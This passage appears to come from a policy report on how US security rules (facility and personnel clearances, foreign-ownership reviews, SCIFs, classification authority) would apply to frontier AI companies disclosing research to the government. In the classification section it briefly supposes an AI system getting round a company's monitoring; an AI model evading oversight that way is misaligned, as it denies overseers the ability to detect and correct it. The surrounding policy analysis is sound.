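Other critics doubt that the reviews are voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* bases this argument on what happened after the order. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it could not release the model widely until officials approved in July. The earliest of the 28 withheld messages about trusted partners dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's launch. The index doesn't name the company, but the dates are consistent with it being OpenAI.

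The licensing argument is more convincing as a description of the pressure on companies than as a claim about the law. The order explicitly denies creating a licensing system, and the export controls rest on a different legal authority. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Even so, a company that watches a competitor's product disappear has good reason to agree to the government's next request. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* similarly concludes that the government can suspend a flagship product with little warning, under criteria the public has never seen. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also speaks of a de facto licensing regime, so the complaint doesn't come only from the administration's usual opponents.

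The government has offered few public arguments in reply. Its fullest answer is the October letter in the FOIA case, which cites national security, confidential business information and privileged advice. The White House did not respond to CBS News. Companies that took part have been more positive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, that the process was "productive", and that he expected close work with government testers to become more important as models improve. His comments are about whether the reviews are useful and don't address the complaint about hidden rules.

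There is a fair case for keeping some of the material secret. If the NSA published its cyber tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and foreign services could learn which attacks the NSA considers difficult. These risks don't apply to the review procedure. The government could publish the length of a review, the agencies involved, the company's right to challenge a decision and the legal basis without revealing any test questions. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic matters that were still unclear in mid-October, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

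The same choice would arise in a system for research disclosures. Companies would have an even stronger interest in the outcome, because they would be handing over their methods under rules that officials could change without telling anyone not involved in the decision.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October President Trump created a new body with a wider remit, the "Super Intelligence Force", named after his preferred term for AI. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported on 4 October that Clayton would lead it. The Force was to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also has a role. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that these appointments showed the administration was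 treating model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

Its first known work was a meeting in late October about how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as a vice chair, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 5 November the Justice Department set up a task force to work with Clayton. The task force will protect American AI technology from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*.

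Neither body has an announced role in collecting research disclosures. Some people in the industry want something similar. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The administration's main response to the summer's safety incidents was a voluntary accord, signed on 29 September, under which companies check their own controls and hire outside auditors, who report to a committee of each company's board. As of early November, the government had not announced any extension of its secret reviews to AI research automation, and the framework was still unpublished.

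## Clearing the company and its premises

Companies hold classified US government information under the National Industrial Security Program, whose rules are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), a Pentagon agency, runs most of the programme and also serves 35 agencies outside the Pentagon. It oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO).

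The programme exists to protect secrets that the government shares with contractors. It is an awkward fit for research disclosures because they go from the company to the government.

### How a company gets a facility clearance

Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a contractor "cannot apply for its own entity eligibility determination", the formal name for a facility clearance. An agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company. The sponsor can act while companies are still bidding for a contract, if the bidders need classified information at that stage.

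The sponsor must explain why the company needs access. Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide from a recruitment site for cleared workers, lists the lack of an obvious need among the five main reasons DCSA rejects sponsorships.

When DCSA accepts a sponsorship, it sends a welcome email. The company then has 20 days, according to National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*, to submit its governance documents, a chart of its owners, a list of key managers, a security agreement with the government (form DD 441) and a certificate about foreign interests (form SF 328). It has 45 days from the email to submit fingerprints and requests for background investigations of its key managers.

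Three posts always require a cleared person: the senior manager, the facility security officer, who runs the security programme, and the official responsible for insider threats. One person can hold more than one of these posts. DCSA decides which other directors, executives and owners need clearances and which ones the board can formally exclude from classified information. Jones warns that an investor with a veto on the board can count as a key manager. At an AI company the senior manager would usually be the chief executive, so a slow investigation of one person could hold up the company's first clearance. When a company that already has a clearance changes its chief executive, by contrast, the board can exclude the new one from classified information until the investigation ends. It can't do this for a new facility security officer or insider threat official.

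Each classified contract comes with a security specification, form DD 254, which states the level of access the work requires and where staff may do it. An agency that wanted to use this form for research disclosures would first have to decide which parts, if any, of an AI company's research were classified.

DCSA decides whether to grant a "facility clearance" based on who owns and controls the company, so the term is slightly misleading. Permission to store classified material is a separate decision. About 5,000 cleared facilities, or 40% of the total, store no classified material, and their staff read it at government sites or on another contractor's premises. An AI company could do the same and avoid converting any of its own offices.

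### How long it takes and what it costs

DCSA publishes no average processing time and says it can't give applicants a timeline. A law firm's guide, Cooley GO's *Facility security clearance basics*, estimates three to six months. DCSA (2026) set much shorter targets in its strategic plan: 14 days for 90% of cases and 30 days for the rest, with any measures against foreign influence in place within 45 days on average.

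These targets depend partly on a new computer system. DCSA plans to have it fully working by the end of fiscal 2027, but Jones, citing GAO, says the part for facility clearances isn't due until fiscal 2028. The 14 days start only when DCSA receives a company's package. DCSA handles 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and sends back 67% as incomplete. It issued 1,132 clearances in fiscal 2025 and had 247 cases pending.

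The government charges no fee for clearing a company. DCSA spent $163.2 million on industrial security in fiscal 2025, or about $13,000 per cleared facility, although this includes development of the new computer system. The company pays for its own compliance, which costs far more if the company stores classified material and needs alarms, approved containers and separate computers.

### Inspections and reports

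DCSA is generally supposed to review each facility every 12 or 18 months. It completed 4,634 reviews in fiscal 2025, some of them remotely. According to its budget figures, it reaches only about half of the facilities due for review each year. Officials told GAO that for every year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many weaknesses.

Between reviews, the company has to report changes in its ownership or key managers, suspicious approaches to its staff, information that casts doubt on a cleared employee, and its own security violations. DCSA recorded 815 violations that were open at some point in fiscal 2025, mostly "data spills", in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. An AI company might find spills especially hard to contain if its research agents routinely copy text between code, chat channels and experiment logs.

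The government wouldn't learn much about AI research automation from these reviews. Inspectors check how a company protects classified information, so they have no reason to ask whether people or AI agents designed its experiments.

### A company that only sends research out

A company that only sends its own research to the government probably wouldn't qualify for a facility clearance, which requires a need to access classified information for a legitimate government purpose. In the hypothetical disclosure, the company already knows its training method, run logs and compute split, none of which is classified. It could deliver all three to cleared officials in a government SCIF without holding a clearance. Wanting vetted employees isn't enough either, because DCSA drops applications from companies whose contracts require background checks but no classified access.

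A company that discloses research to the government might need a clearance to receive classified information in return. Officials might want to ask a question that reveals what they know about a foreign laboratory's methods, explain the classified result of an NSA model review, or warn the company about spies. Gekker and colleagues recommend sharing classified threat intelligence with AI companies, and *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) includes intelligence-sharing among its options for voluntary cooperation. A company would also need a clearance if the government could lawfully classify its research and did so, since its offices would then hold classified material.

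The rule allows a limited clearance for narrow purposes like this one, covering a single agreement and only the sponsoring agency's information. The agency has to show a compelling need and formally accept the risk, and the clearance lasts only as long as the need. This would suit a disclosure programme better than a full clearance, but the company would still have to meet the other requirements.

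A separate branch of the programme, run by the Department of Homeland Security, shares classified information with companies that operate critical infrastructure, without requiring a procurement contract. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recommends designating frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure so that they get more threat intelligence and help with incidents. That designation might also let them receive classified information through this branch.

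The Pentagon has also begun to loosen the link between clearances and contracts. *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in early September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, announced a plan to speed up clearances for startups. The resulting 36-month pilot, CLASS ACT, opened on 24 September. It lets selected companies get a sponsor for a Top Secret facility clearance before they have a specific classified contract. Mondaq's *New DIU Program Creates Pathway For Nontraditional Contractors To Obtain Facility Clearances* describes the "catch-22" behind the pilot, in which a company may need classified information to show that its product is useful but can't get a clearance until someone has classified work for it. The first round sought technology to counter unmanned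 craft at sea, and investment firms that back such technology. A later round could cover AI, but the purpose would still be to give companies access to government secrets.

Congress could instead authorise inspections of AI companies without treating them as defence contractors. Mitch and colleagues outline a system in which a new institute in the Commerce Department would set security standards for developers of high-risk models, inspect their premises and try to break into their computers. The institute's authority would come from a statute, so it would apply whether or not a company had classified information. Mitch and colleagues expect this system to be the most secure of the options they consider and the most burdensome for companies.

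### Foreign investors

DCSA won't clear a company that is under too much foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The company uses Standard Form 328 to report foreign shareholdings of 5% or more, any power foreign parties have to appoint directors, foreign debts, revenue from abroad and contracts with foreign parties. Vague answers about those contracts are among the most common reasons DCSA returns a package. A frontier AI company with customers in dozens of countries and data-centre deals abroad would have a lot to report on the form.

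Foreign investment doesn't automatically rule a company out. Section 117.11 of the rule provides five main remedies, which depend on how much power the foreign investor has:

| Investor's position | Remedy | What the company does | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns shares but has no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board acknowledges the holding and certifies that the investor will get no classified information | No special limit |
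| Has a right to a board seat but doesn't control the company | Security control agreement | At least one cleared outside director joins the board to oversee security | No special limit |
| Controls the company and keeps a voice in running it | Special security agreement | Cleared outside directors outnumber the investor's representatives | The most sensitive categories may need further approval |
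| Controls the company but gives up most of its voting rights | Proxy agreement | Cleared US citizens approved by the government vote the investor's shares | No special limit |
| Controls the company but transfers its shares | Voting trust | Cleared US trustees take legal title to the shares and vote them | No special limit |

The further approval, called a national interest determination, requires an agency to conclude that giving a foreign-controlled company Top Secret or similarly sensitive information serves the national interest. For Restricted Data, communications security material and the intelligence material that SCIFs protect, the agency that controls the information must also agree. ISOO explains that a company can start using one category of information while it waits for approval to use another.

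Anthropic's investors include state funds from Singapore and Qatar, and the Japanese company SoftBank is a major investor in OpenAI. If a foreign investor has a minority stake and no right to a board seat, a board resolution would normally be enough. If the investor has the right to appoint a director, the company would probably need a security control agreement. Proxy agreements and voting trusts are for companies under foreign control, so they are unlikely to be necessary unless one of these investors gains much more power.

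DCSA also looks at control that doesn't come from owning shares. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, is an independent body that can elect a majority of the company's directors, so DCSA would probably want to know who its trustees are. AI companies have been raising money often, and every large funding round could change the answers on the form.

Google DeepMind's parent company is American, but its own headquarters and much of its research are in London. The rule limits clearances to companies organised under US law and located in the United States or its territories, so no FOCI remedy would make a British company eligible. The American parent could hold a clearance, but that clearance wouldn't extend to the London premises.

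The government may soon review foreign ownership even when a company does no classified work. In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed applying FOCI reviews to contractors with unclassified defence contracts worth more than $5 million. National Law Review's *Defense Contractors Face Expansion of National Security Disclosure and Mitigation Requirements* reports an official estimate that this would cover about 37,740 organisations. An AI company that sold chatbots to the Pentagon might then have to submit the SF 328. If DCSA found a risk that the company could reduce, the company would have 90 days to put an approved plan in place. The proposal does not specify which of the remedies would apply to companies without clearances.

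### Keeping code and run logs in a SCIF

A company with a facility clearance still needs separate accreditation to use a room as a SCIF. Intelligence Community Directive 705 sets the standards for these rooms. Before the company builds a new one, an agency has to agree that it is necessary. The company also submits a construction security plan, which covers, for example, who may work on the site. An accrediting official then checks the finished room, including its walls, doors, alarms and soundproofing, and decides whether to accredit it.

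The Pentagon plans to make secure rooms easier to find. On 3 September 2026 it announced that it will place about 50 mobile SCIFs at military bases and sites used by industry. Mondaq's *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities For Cleared Contractors* stresses that companies still need facility clearances to do classified work in them. A mobile SCIF would be a good place for officials to read a two-page training method on paper.

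The 300 run logs are harder to accommodate because officials would need computers to search them. Accrediting the room doesn't approve the computers inside it, and a separate official has to authorise each classified system. Files that go onto a classified system generally can't leave until someone has reviewed them, even if they were unclassified when they arrived. Officials could avoid this by using an isolated computer approved for unclassified work. If they wanted to search the logs with an AI model, they would have to install one on that computer, since connecting it to a commercial service would end its isolation.

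Repeating experiments to check the logs would require much more. A server with eight H100 chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as several electric ovens, and needs cooling to match. Each extra duct or cable through the wall of a SCIF could let sound or signals escape, so designers have to protect it. One server might fit in a specially built room, but repeating a frontier-scale training run would take a secure data centre. Officials could instead watch the company repeat a small experiment on its own machines, but they would then have to trust those machines or find a way to check them.

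### The Department of Energy's separate system

The Department of Energy grants its own facility clearances and conducts its own FOCI reviews. For most contractors the process resembles DCSA's, in that the department has classified work to give out and the company needs access to do it.

A company can also apply for a permit to access Restricted Data under 10 CFR Part 725. It must show that it has a use for the information in its "business, trade or profession". The permits cover civilian uses of nuclear energy, and the system dates from the 1950s, when the government wanted private companies to develop nuclear power. 10 CFR Part 1016 sets the rules for protecting the information. Permit holders need a facility clearance from the department, cleared staff and approved storage arrangements.

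Unlike the Pentagon's system, the permit system lets a company apply on its own initiative, without a government contract, which could be useful for AI. But a permit still gives the company access to the government's information, and it wouldn't cover an AI training method that contained no nuclear information. If Congress created an AI evaluation programme in the department, as Hawley and Blumenthal proposed, it could write a similar permit for companies that disclose research, with rules about what the government may do with that research.

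### What AI companies already have

Outsiders have trouble finding out which frontier AI companies hold facility clearances. The government doesn't publish a list, and the rule forbids contractors from using a clearance for advertising or promotion. They may still advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance, so job adverts are one of the better public clues.

In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude models for national security customers and said that agencies were already using them in classified settings. OpenAI said in early 2026 that cleared staff would be involved when the Pentagon used its models on classified networks. Employees can't normally see classified information until the government has cleared their employer, so this suggests that OpenAI or a subsidiary has a facility clearance or expected to get one. CSIS reports that Los Alamos National Laboratory runs OpenAI's reasoning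 models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research.

A model on a classified network is weak evidence that its developer has a clearance. An agency can run a copy on its own computers, or a cloud company with a clearance can host it. Even if an AI company has a clearance, the clearance may cover very little of its research. DCSA processes parent companies and subsidiaries separately, so a company could put its government work in a cleared subsidiary and leave its research division uncleared.

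CSIS warns that the national laboratories, which would be an obvious place to receive research disclosures, do much of their AI work on unclassified systems that are less isolated than the networks for nuclear weapons work. It also warns that every new partner gives hackers another way in, and recommends keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. A company's unclassified training method could easily end up on one of those systems unless the laboratory agreed to protect it more strongly than its legal status required.

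## Clearing reviewers and company staff, and the effect on hiring

Even if a company has a facility clearance, each employee needs a personnel clearance to read classified information. Personnel clearances usually take months and are open only to US citizens. These limits would affect both sides of a disclosure programme. The government would need reviewers who understand frontier research and hold clearances, and many of the companies' researchers come from abroad.

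### From sponsorship to continuous vetting

People can't apply for a clearance on their own. An agency sponsors its own staff, and a cleared company sponsors employees whose work requires classified information. The candidate fills in a questionnaire, Standard Form 86, about the personal history that investigators will check. Many of the questions go back seven or ten years. The government has begun to introduce a simpler form, but the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees reform of the vetting system, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that only a little over 300 were completed from April to June 2026.

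DCSA, the agency that clears companies, also investigates most candidates. For a Secret clearance, investigators rely mainly on records. For Top Secret, they also interview the candidate and may speak to employers, neighbours, friends and relatives. Some agencies go further, such as the CIA, which adds a polygraph. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, a former intelligence official calls the CIA's process "uniquely intimidating, intrusive and exhausting".

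An adjudicator then decides the case under 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, finances, drug use and past handling of protected information. Each guideline lists reasons for concern and circumstances that can reduce it. A naturalised American with parents in Beijing, for example, could still get a clearance, but the adjudicator would ask whether the Chinese government could use the parents to pressure the candidate. The adjudicator weighs the whole record and resolves any remaining doubt against the candidate. A contractor's employee who faces a refusal can ask for a hearing.

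A successful candidate signs a nondisclosure agreement, which lasts for life and can restrict what they publish. They also enter continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check criminal, financial and other records for signs of trouble. Continuous vetting has almost entirely replaced reinvestigation every few years. DCSA stopped offering routine reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions.

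The Department of Energy issues its own clearances, which it calls access authorizations. The investigations match those for the Defense Department's levels, but the permissions differ for nuclear Restricted Data:

| Energy Department authorization | Equivalent Defense Department level | National security information | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Secret | Up to Secret | Confidential only |
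| Q | Top Secret | Up to Top Secret | Up to Top Secret |

A Q authorization or a Top Secret clearance does not give access to all information classified at that level. The holder must also have a need to know, and the intelligence material protected in SCIFs requires a further approval.

### Six to eight months for a contractor

The official figures differ according to whom they cover and which cases they include.

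| What the figure measures | Top Secret or high-risk cases | Secret or moderate-risk cases |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' employees, whole process, all cases, latest 2026 figures | 243 days | 197 days |
| All of government, whole process, fastest 90% of cases, January to March 2026 | 148 days | 85 days |
| DCSA's investigation alone, all cases, April to June 2026 | 82 days | 57 days |
| Government target for the whole process | 75 days | 40 days |

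The contractor figures are the best guide for AI companies. They come from a DCSA presentation reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. The government-wide figures are lower partly because they leave out the slowest cases. They also include large numbers of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) explains.

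Clearance times have fallen across government. The fastest 90% of initial Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days in early 2025, according to *Personnel Vetting*, Czyz's (2026) testimony to Congress for GAO. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because GAO considers the government's timeliness data too unreliable for proper oversight. For example, the Performance Accountability Council's main report gives 67 days for the fastest 90% of high-risk investigations from April to June 2026, while its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives 60.

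DCSA hopes AI will speed up background investigations. The agency says the technology is already making a large difference, according to *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). But faster investigations would remove only part of the delay. The average Top Secret case for a contractor takes 97 days to investigate and 126 days to adjudicate.

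About 80% of people going through federal vetting begin work early, after a preliminary check, although the council bases this figure on reports from only about half of agencies. To read classified files before the full investigation ends, they also need an interim clearance. The government can grant one, but it is then trusting someone it knows less about.

An agency would have to clear reviewers before a company reported a breakthrough. Some AI methods lose their value within weeks, so if the agency began an eight-month clearance process after the report, the method might no longer be worth protecting by the time the reviewers were cleared.

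### Finding reviewers who understand the research

A cleared official who can't interpret the 300 run logs in the hypothetical disclosure would have to rely on the company's explanation. An uncleared machine-learning researcher could lawfully interpret the logs while they were unclassified, but couldn't compare the method with classified intelligence about foreign laboratories.

The government could look for people with both qualifications at the national laboratories, where many scientists already hold Q authorizations and some work on machine learning. These scientists could start quickly, although experience with scientific computing doesn't necessarily prepare someone to judge a frontier training run. The government could also clear university researchers as part-time advisers. One precedent is JASON, a group of independent scientists that began advising the government on classified problems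 in 1960.

Researchers from AI companies would probably understand the logs best. But they are expensive to hire, may own shares in a competitor, and may want to return to the industry. A clearance wouldn't resolve these conflicts of interest, so the agency would also need rules on shareholdings and future jobs.

Need-to-know rules would further reduce the number of available reviewers. An agency might assign different people to each company so that no single office knew every company's methods. Four reviewers for each of five companies would then require 20 cleared experts, and more to cover holidays and resignations.

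### A small cleared team inside the company

A company and its staff need clearances only to receive or produce classified material. Suppose US intelligence has learned that a foreign laboratory may be using a similar training method. Officials want to ask the company about it, but the question would reveal what they know, so it is classified. The company's chief executive, facility security officer and two researchers hold clearances, so they go to a government SCIF, hear the question and answer what they can.

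This works well if one of the two researchers helped develop the method. If neither did, they have to learn about it from colleagues who can't be told the reason. General questions would be safe but might not get the right answer. An attentive colleague could infer what the government had discovered from a precise question about experiment 212. The team could also misunderstand a technical detail and pass on the mistake, with nobody in the room able to correct it.

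Mitch and colleagues describe a trade-off in which clearances let the government share more with a company but limit how many people there can hear it. Their alternative is a "tearline", a declassified summary that gives the company the useful facts without revealing the source. In the invented case, officials might say only that they wanted to know whether the method works on smaller chips. The inventors could then answer it themselves.

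A small team also makes the company dependent on a few people. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly restrictive personnel rules can create single points of failure. If one of the two cleared researchers resigned, the company would lose half of its cleared technical expertise, and clearing a replacement would take about eight months on average.

The problem is worse if the government classifies the method itself. The uncleared inventors would still remember it, but could no longer work on it or read new results, and the cleared team would lose the people who understood it best. If AI agents devised the method, the company might replace some of this expertise by running a copy of the model on an approved classified computer. This may be easier than clearing the researchers, although the cleared team would still need to know enough to check the model's work.

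Clearance rules can't remove the risk that an expert who loses access will take their knowledge to a rival. In 1950 the United States withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, because of alleged Communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and became a leader of its missile programme. His case is unusual, and the US government also kept him in the country against his will, which is unlikely to have encouraged loyalty.

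### The citizenship rule and its exception

Executive Order 12968, signed in 1995, limits eligibility for classified information to US citizens. Naturalised citizens and people with a second nationality can qualify, but permanent residents can't, however long they have lived in the country.

The order has a narrow exception for non-citizens with special expertise. An agency with a compelling reason can give them limited access for a specific project or contract if investigators can examine the previous ten years of their lives. They may see only information that the US government could release to their own country. For contractors' employees, this permission is called a limited access authorization. It isn't a clearance, goes no higher than Secret, and excludes Restricted Data and intelligence information.

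This exception might help a British or Canadian researcher whose knowledge was essential to a project. It would hardly help a Chinese citizen, because the government would first have to decide that it could release the information to China. If Congress protected AI research under the rules for Restricted Data, the exception would not help anyone.

A company can't avoid the problem by hiring only citizens for all its research. Federal law generally forbids employers to reserve jobs for citizens unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A company could therefore restrict a classified project to citizens but would usually have to keep its other research jobs open to foreigners authorised to work in the country.

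### How many AI researchers are foreign

Frontier AI companies don't publish the citizenship of their research staff, and the available figures mostly measure something slightly different.

When Meta introduced its superintelligence laboratory in mid-2025, it named 11 researchers it had recruited. The New York Times reported that all 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China. A study published the same year by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions.

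Older data covering more people come from the think tank MacroPolo, which studied authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of the top fifth of researchers working at US institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Unlike MacroPolo's study, the National Science Foundation's surveys record immigration status. In recent years, people on temporary visas have earned roughly six in ten US computer science doctorates.

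None of these figures gives the proportion of non-citizens on a frontier project. Eleven star recruits aren't a representative sample, and someone born or educated in China may have become an American citizen. The doctorate figures measure status at graduation, so they don't reflect later naturalisation, and they exclude the many engineers at AI companies who have no doctorate. A share between 30% and 60% seems plausible for a research team, but that range is only a judgement.

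### An illustration with 100 researchers

Suppose a project has 100 researchers and the government classifies it as Top Secret. The following assumptions are invented, except for the processing time:

- 50 of the researchers are not US citizens, and none gets an exception;
- one in ten of the citizens refuses to apply;
- one in 20 of those who apply drops out or fails;
- nobody has a clearance already, and the process takes the contractor average of 243 days.

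Of the 50 citizens, 45 apply and about 43 receive clearances. The project therefore loses 57 people, 50 of them because of the citizenship rule. Without interim clearances, it would have nobody for some months.

The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If 30 of the researchers were non-citizens, about 60 people could stay, compared with only about 34 if 60 were non-citizens. Making the clearance process faster or friendlier would do little to change these totals.

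The average retention rate also may not show whether the company keeps its most important knowledge. Suppose five of the 100 understand the method thoroughly, and each independently has a 43% chance of staying. The chance that at least one stays is about 94%, but the chance that all five stay is only about 1.5%. The company would probably keep someone who could explain the method to officials, but it would almost certainly lose some of the people best able to improve it.

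### Evidence from nuclear laboratories and defence firms

Few people have measured whether clearances deter good candidates, though many assert it. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified people have given up on government work because of the vetting, but doesn't estimate how many. IANS's *US security clearances stuck in limbo* reports a February 2026 hearing at which Representative Kweisi Mfume complained that engineers and scientists sometimes wait months or years for clearances. For defence contractors, ClearanceJobs describes qualified workers sitting idle and an industry that competes hard for people who already have clearances. ClearanceJobs makes money from that competition, so better data is needed to confirm its description.

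In 1999 the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American physicist whom officials suspected of spying for China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before the case largely collapsed and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information. Some Asian American academics called for a boycott of jobs at the weapons laboratories, and in July 2000 the New York Times reported that scientists of Asian descent were staying away from them.

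Lee was a citizen and had held a Q clearance, so the reaction was mainly to what many saw as racial profiling. That reaction is still relevant to AI companies, where researchers of Chinese origin are a large part of the workforce. Even those who could get clearances might avoid an employer if they expected to be treated as suspects during vetting.

Nuclear laboratories and defence firms show that organisations can do excellent technical work under clearance rules, but their experience may not transfer well to AI companies. A weapons designer who dislikes the rules has few other places to design weapons, while an AI researcher can move to an unclassified project, a university or a competitor. The rules would therefore affect hiring less if the government imposed them on every frontier company, although researchers could still leave the country.

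### What vetting catches and what it misses

The best argument for accepting some of these drawbacks is that AI companies are already losing secrets to insiders. The former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets took thousands of pages of material, including hardware designs and training software. Gekker and colleagues also describe North Korean operatives who got US technology jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. Fingerprints and interviews would make that kind of fraud much harder.

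A clearance rule would also have kept the Google engineer away from the material, because he was a Chinese citizen. But it would have excluded all his non-citizen colleagues as well, including those who stole nothing. Citizenship is a crude test of loyalty. At Los Alamos during the war, both Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with the British team, and Theodore Hall, who was born in New York, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb.

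The RAND proposals from Mitch and colleagues would widen access to government vetting, and two of the three could avoid the citizenship rule:

| Proposal | Who could take part | What the company would get |
|---|---|---|
| Extend security clearances to staff in sensitive jobs, even without a federal contract | US citizens | Employees who can read classified information |
| Run selected background checks without issuing a clearance | Possibly foreign nationals as well | An assessment of the risk, leaving the company to decide what to do |
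| Compare names with government security databases | People seeking sensitive jobs | A pass or fail for each category of concern |

The middle proposal seems the most useful for protecting research methods, because it would check for links to foreign intelligence and could cover the whole team, but it would require new legal authority. The database check is simpler and has a precedent at chemical plants, where the government once screened employees for links to terrorism and identified at least ten suspects. However, someone who plans to steal a training method may not appear in any database.

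Mitch and colleagues also warn about false alarms. If a check wrongly flagged 1% of honest employees, a company with 2,000 staff would have about 20 innocent people flagged. If the company saw only a pass or fail, it couldn't easily tell which results were mistakes. They also worry that vetting AI staff would add to DCSA's delays, but the effect would probably be modest. DCSA conducts around 2 million investigations a year, so 5,000 AI researchers would add 0.25%, although thorough investigations take much more work than basic ones.

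Vetting at the start of a job can't predict what someone will do decades later. Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, and passed two polygraph tests after that. Continuous vetting should help detect changes in people after they are hired, particularly debt or trouble with the police. It might not detect a change of political beliefs, or someone like Jack Teixeira, a young airman with a Top Secret clearance who shared military secrets with an online chat group.

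Continuous vetting also produces more alerts than the government can easily handle. Czyz reports that alerts rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the number awaiting further investigation tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. Companies told DCSA that they had no reliable timetable for resolving these cases. Until DCSA resolves a case, a dangerous employee may keep their access and an innocent one may be unable to move to a new project.

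People with clearances also remain attractive targets for spies. Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry* summarises about 2,900 incidents in fiscal 2025 in which foreigners sought sensitive information or technology from cleared companies. Cleared experts were the main target in 28% of them, though the figures don't show whether spies pursued them for their clearances or their knowledge. One benefit of the system is that cleared companies report suspicious contacts, and they sent DCSA more than 22,000 such reports. An AI company could ask its uncleared staff to report these approaches too.

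Vetting also creates sensitive files that need protection. In 2015, hackers stole the vetting files of more than 22 million people from the U.S. Office of Personnel Management. Similar files on AI researchers would list their debts, foreign relatives and past mistakes, which a foreign intelligence service could use to decide whom to approach. A company can reduce the risk of espionage without collecting this information by giving fewer people access to each method. This restriction applies equally to citizens and non-citizens, and can begin without waiting for DCSA.

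## When the government can classify a company's own research

US officials generally can't classify research that a company did with its own money and without using government secrets. The Obama administration's Executive Order 13526 allows classification only if the government owns or controls the information, or if it was produced by or for the government. This is less certain once a company has given an agency a copy, because the order never defines "control". Nuclear information is an exception, since it can be classified under the Atomic Energy Act even when a private company produces it.

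The ownership condition is easier to change than it would be in a statute, because a president can rewrite an executive order without Congress. The 2009 order replaced one from 1995.

### The conditions for classifying information

The order sets four conditions for classifying something for the first time, and all of them have to hold.

The decision to classify research has to come from an official with written authority to make it. At the Department of Commerce, CAISI's parent department, only three people have that authority: the secretary, the director for security and a deputy under secretary at the bureau that runs export controls. None of them can classify anything above Secret. If CAISI's staff thought an analysis they had written should be Top Secret, they would have to send it to another agency, which would have 30 days to decide.

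The information must also fall under one of eight subjects. One is "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", which is broad enough to include almost any important training method. Another is the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security, which might include a report on how an AI system got round a company's monitoring.

The official must expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage. The damage would be easy to describe for the two-page method in the invented disclosure, because a foreign developer short of chips could use it to train better models. It would be harder to describe for last quarter's compute split. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) tells officials to be ready to put the specific damage in writing if someone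 challenges them or the matter reaches court. It also tells them to analyse factors including uniqueness, technological lead time and the ability to protect the information. A company whose rivals already knew the method could use all three to argue against classification.

The remaining condition, government ownership or control, is the main obstacle to classifying private AI research. NSA's *Policy Manual 1-52* (2021) repeats this condition word for word, so the condition also binds the agency that decides which frontier models the government's secret reviews cover.

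### Does handing over a document give the government control?

In everyday language, an agency controls a document locked in its safe. Similarly, courts applying the Freedom of Information Act normally treat a document as an agency record if the agency obtained it from a company and holds it for official business. If "control" meant the same thing in the executive order, submitting a training method to an agency would be enough to make it eligible for classification.

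The directive that implements the order supports the opposite reading. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) defines control as "the authority of the agency that originates information" to regulate access to it. An agency that receives a company's training method didn't originate it, and has no general authority over who reads it in the company's offices.

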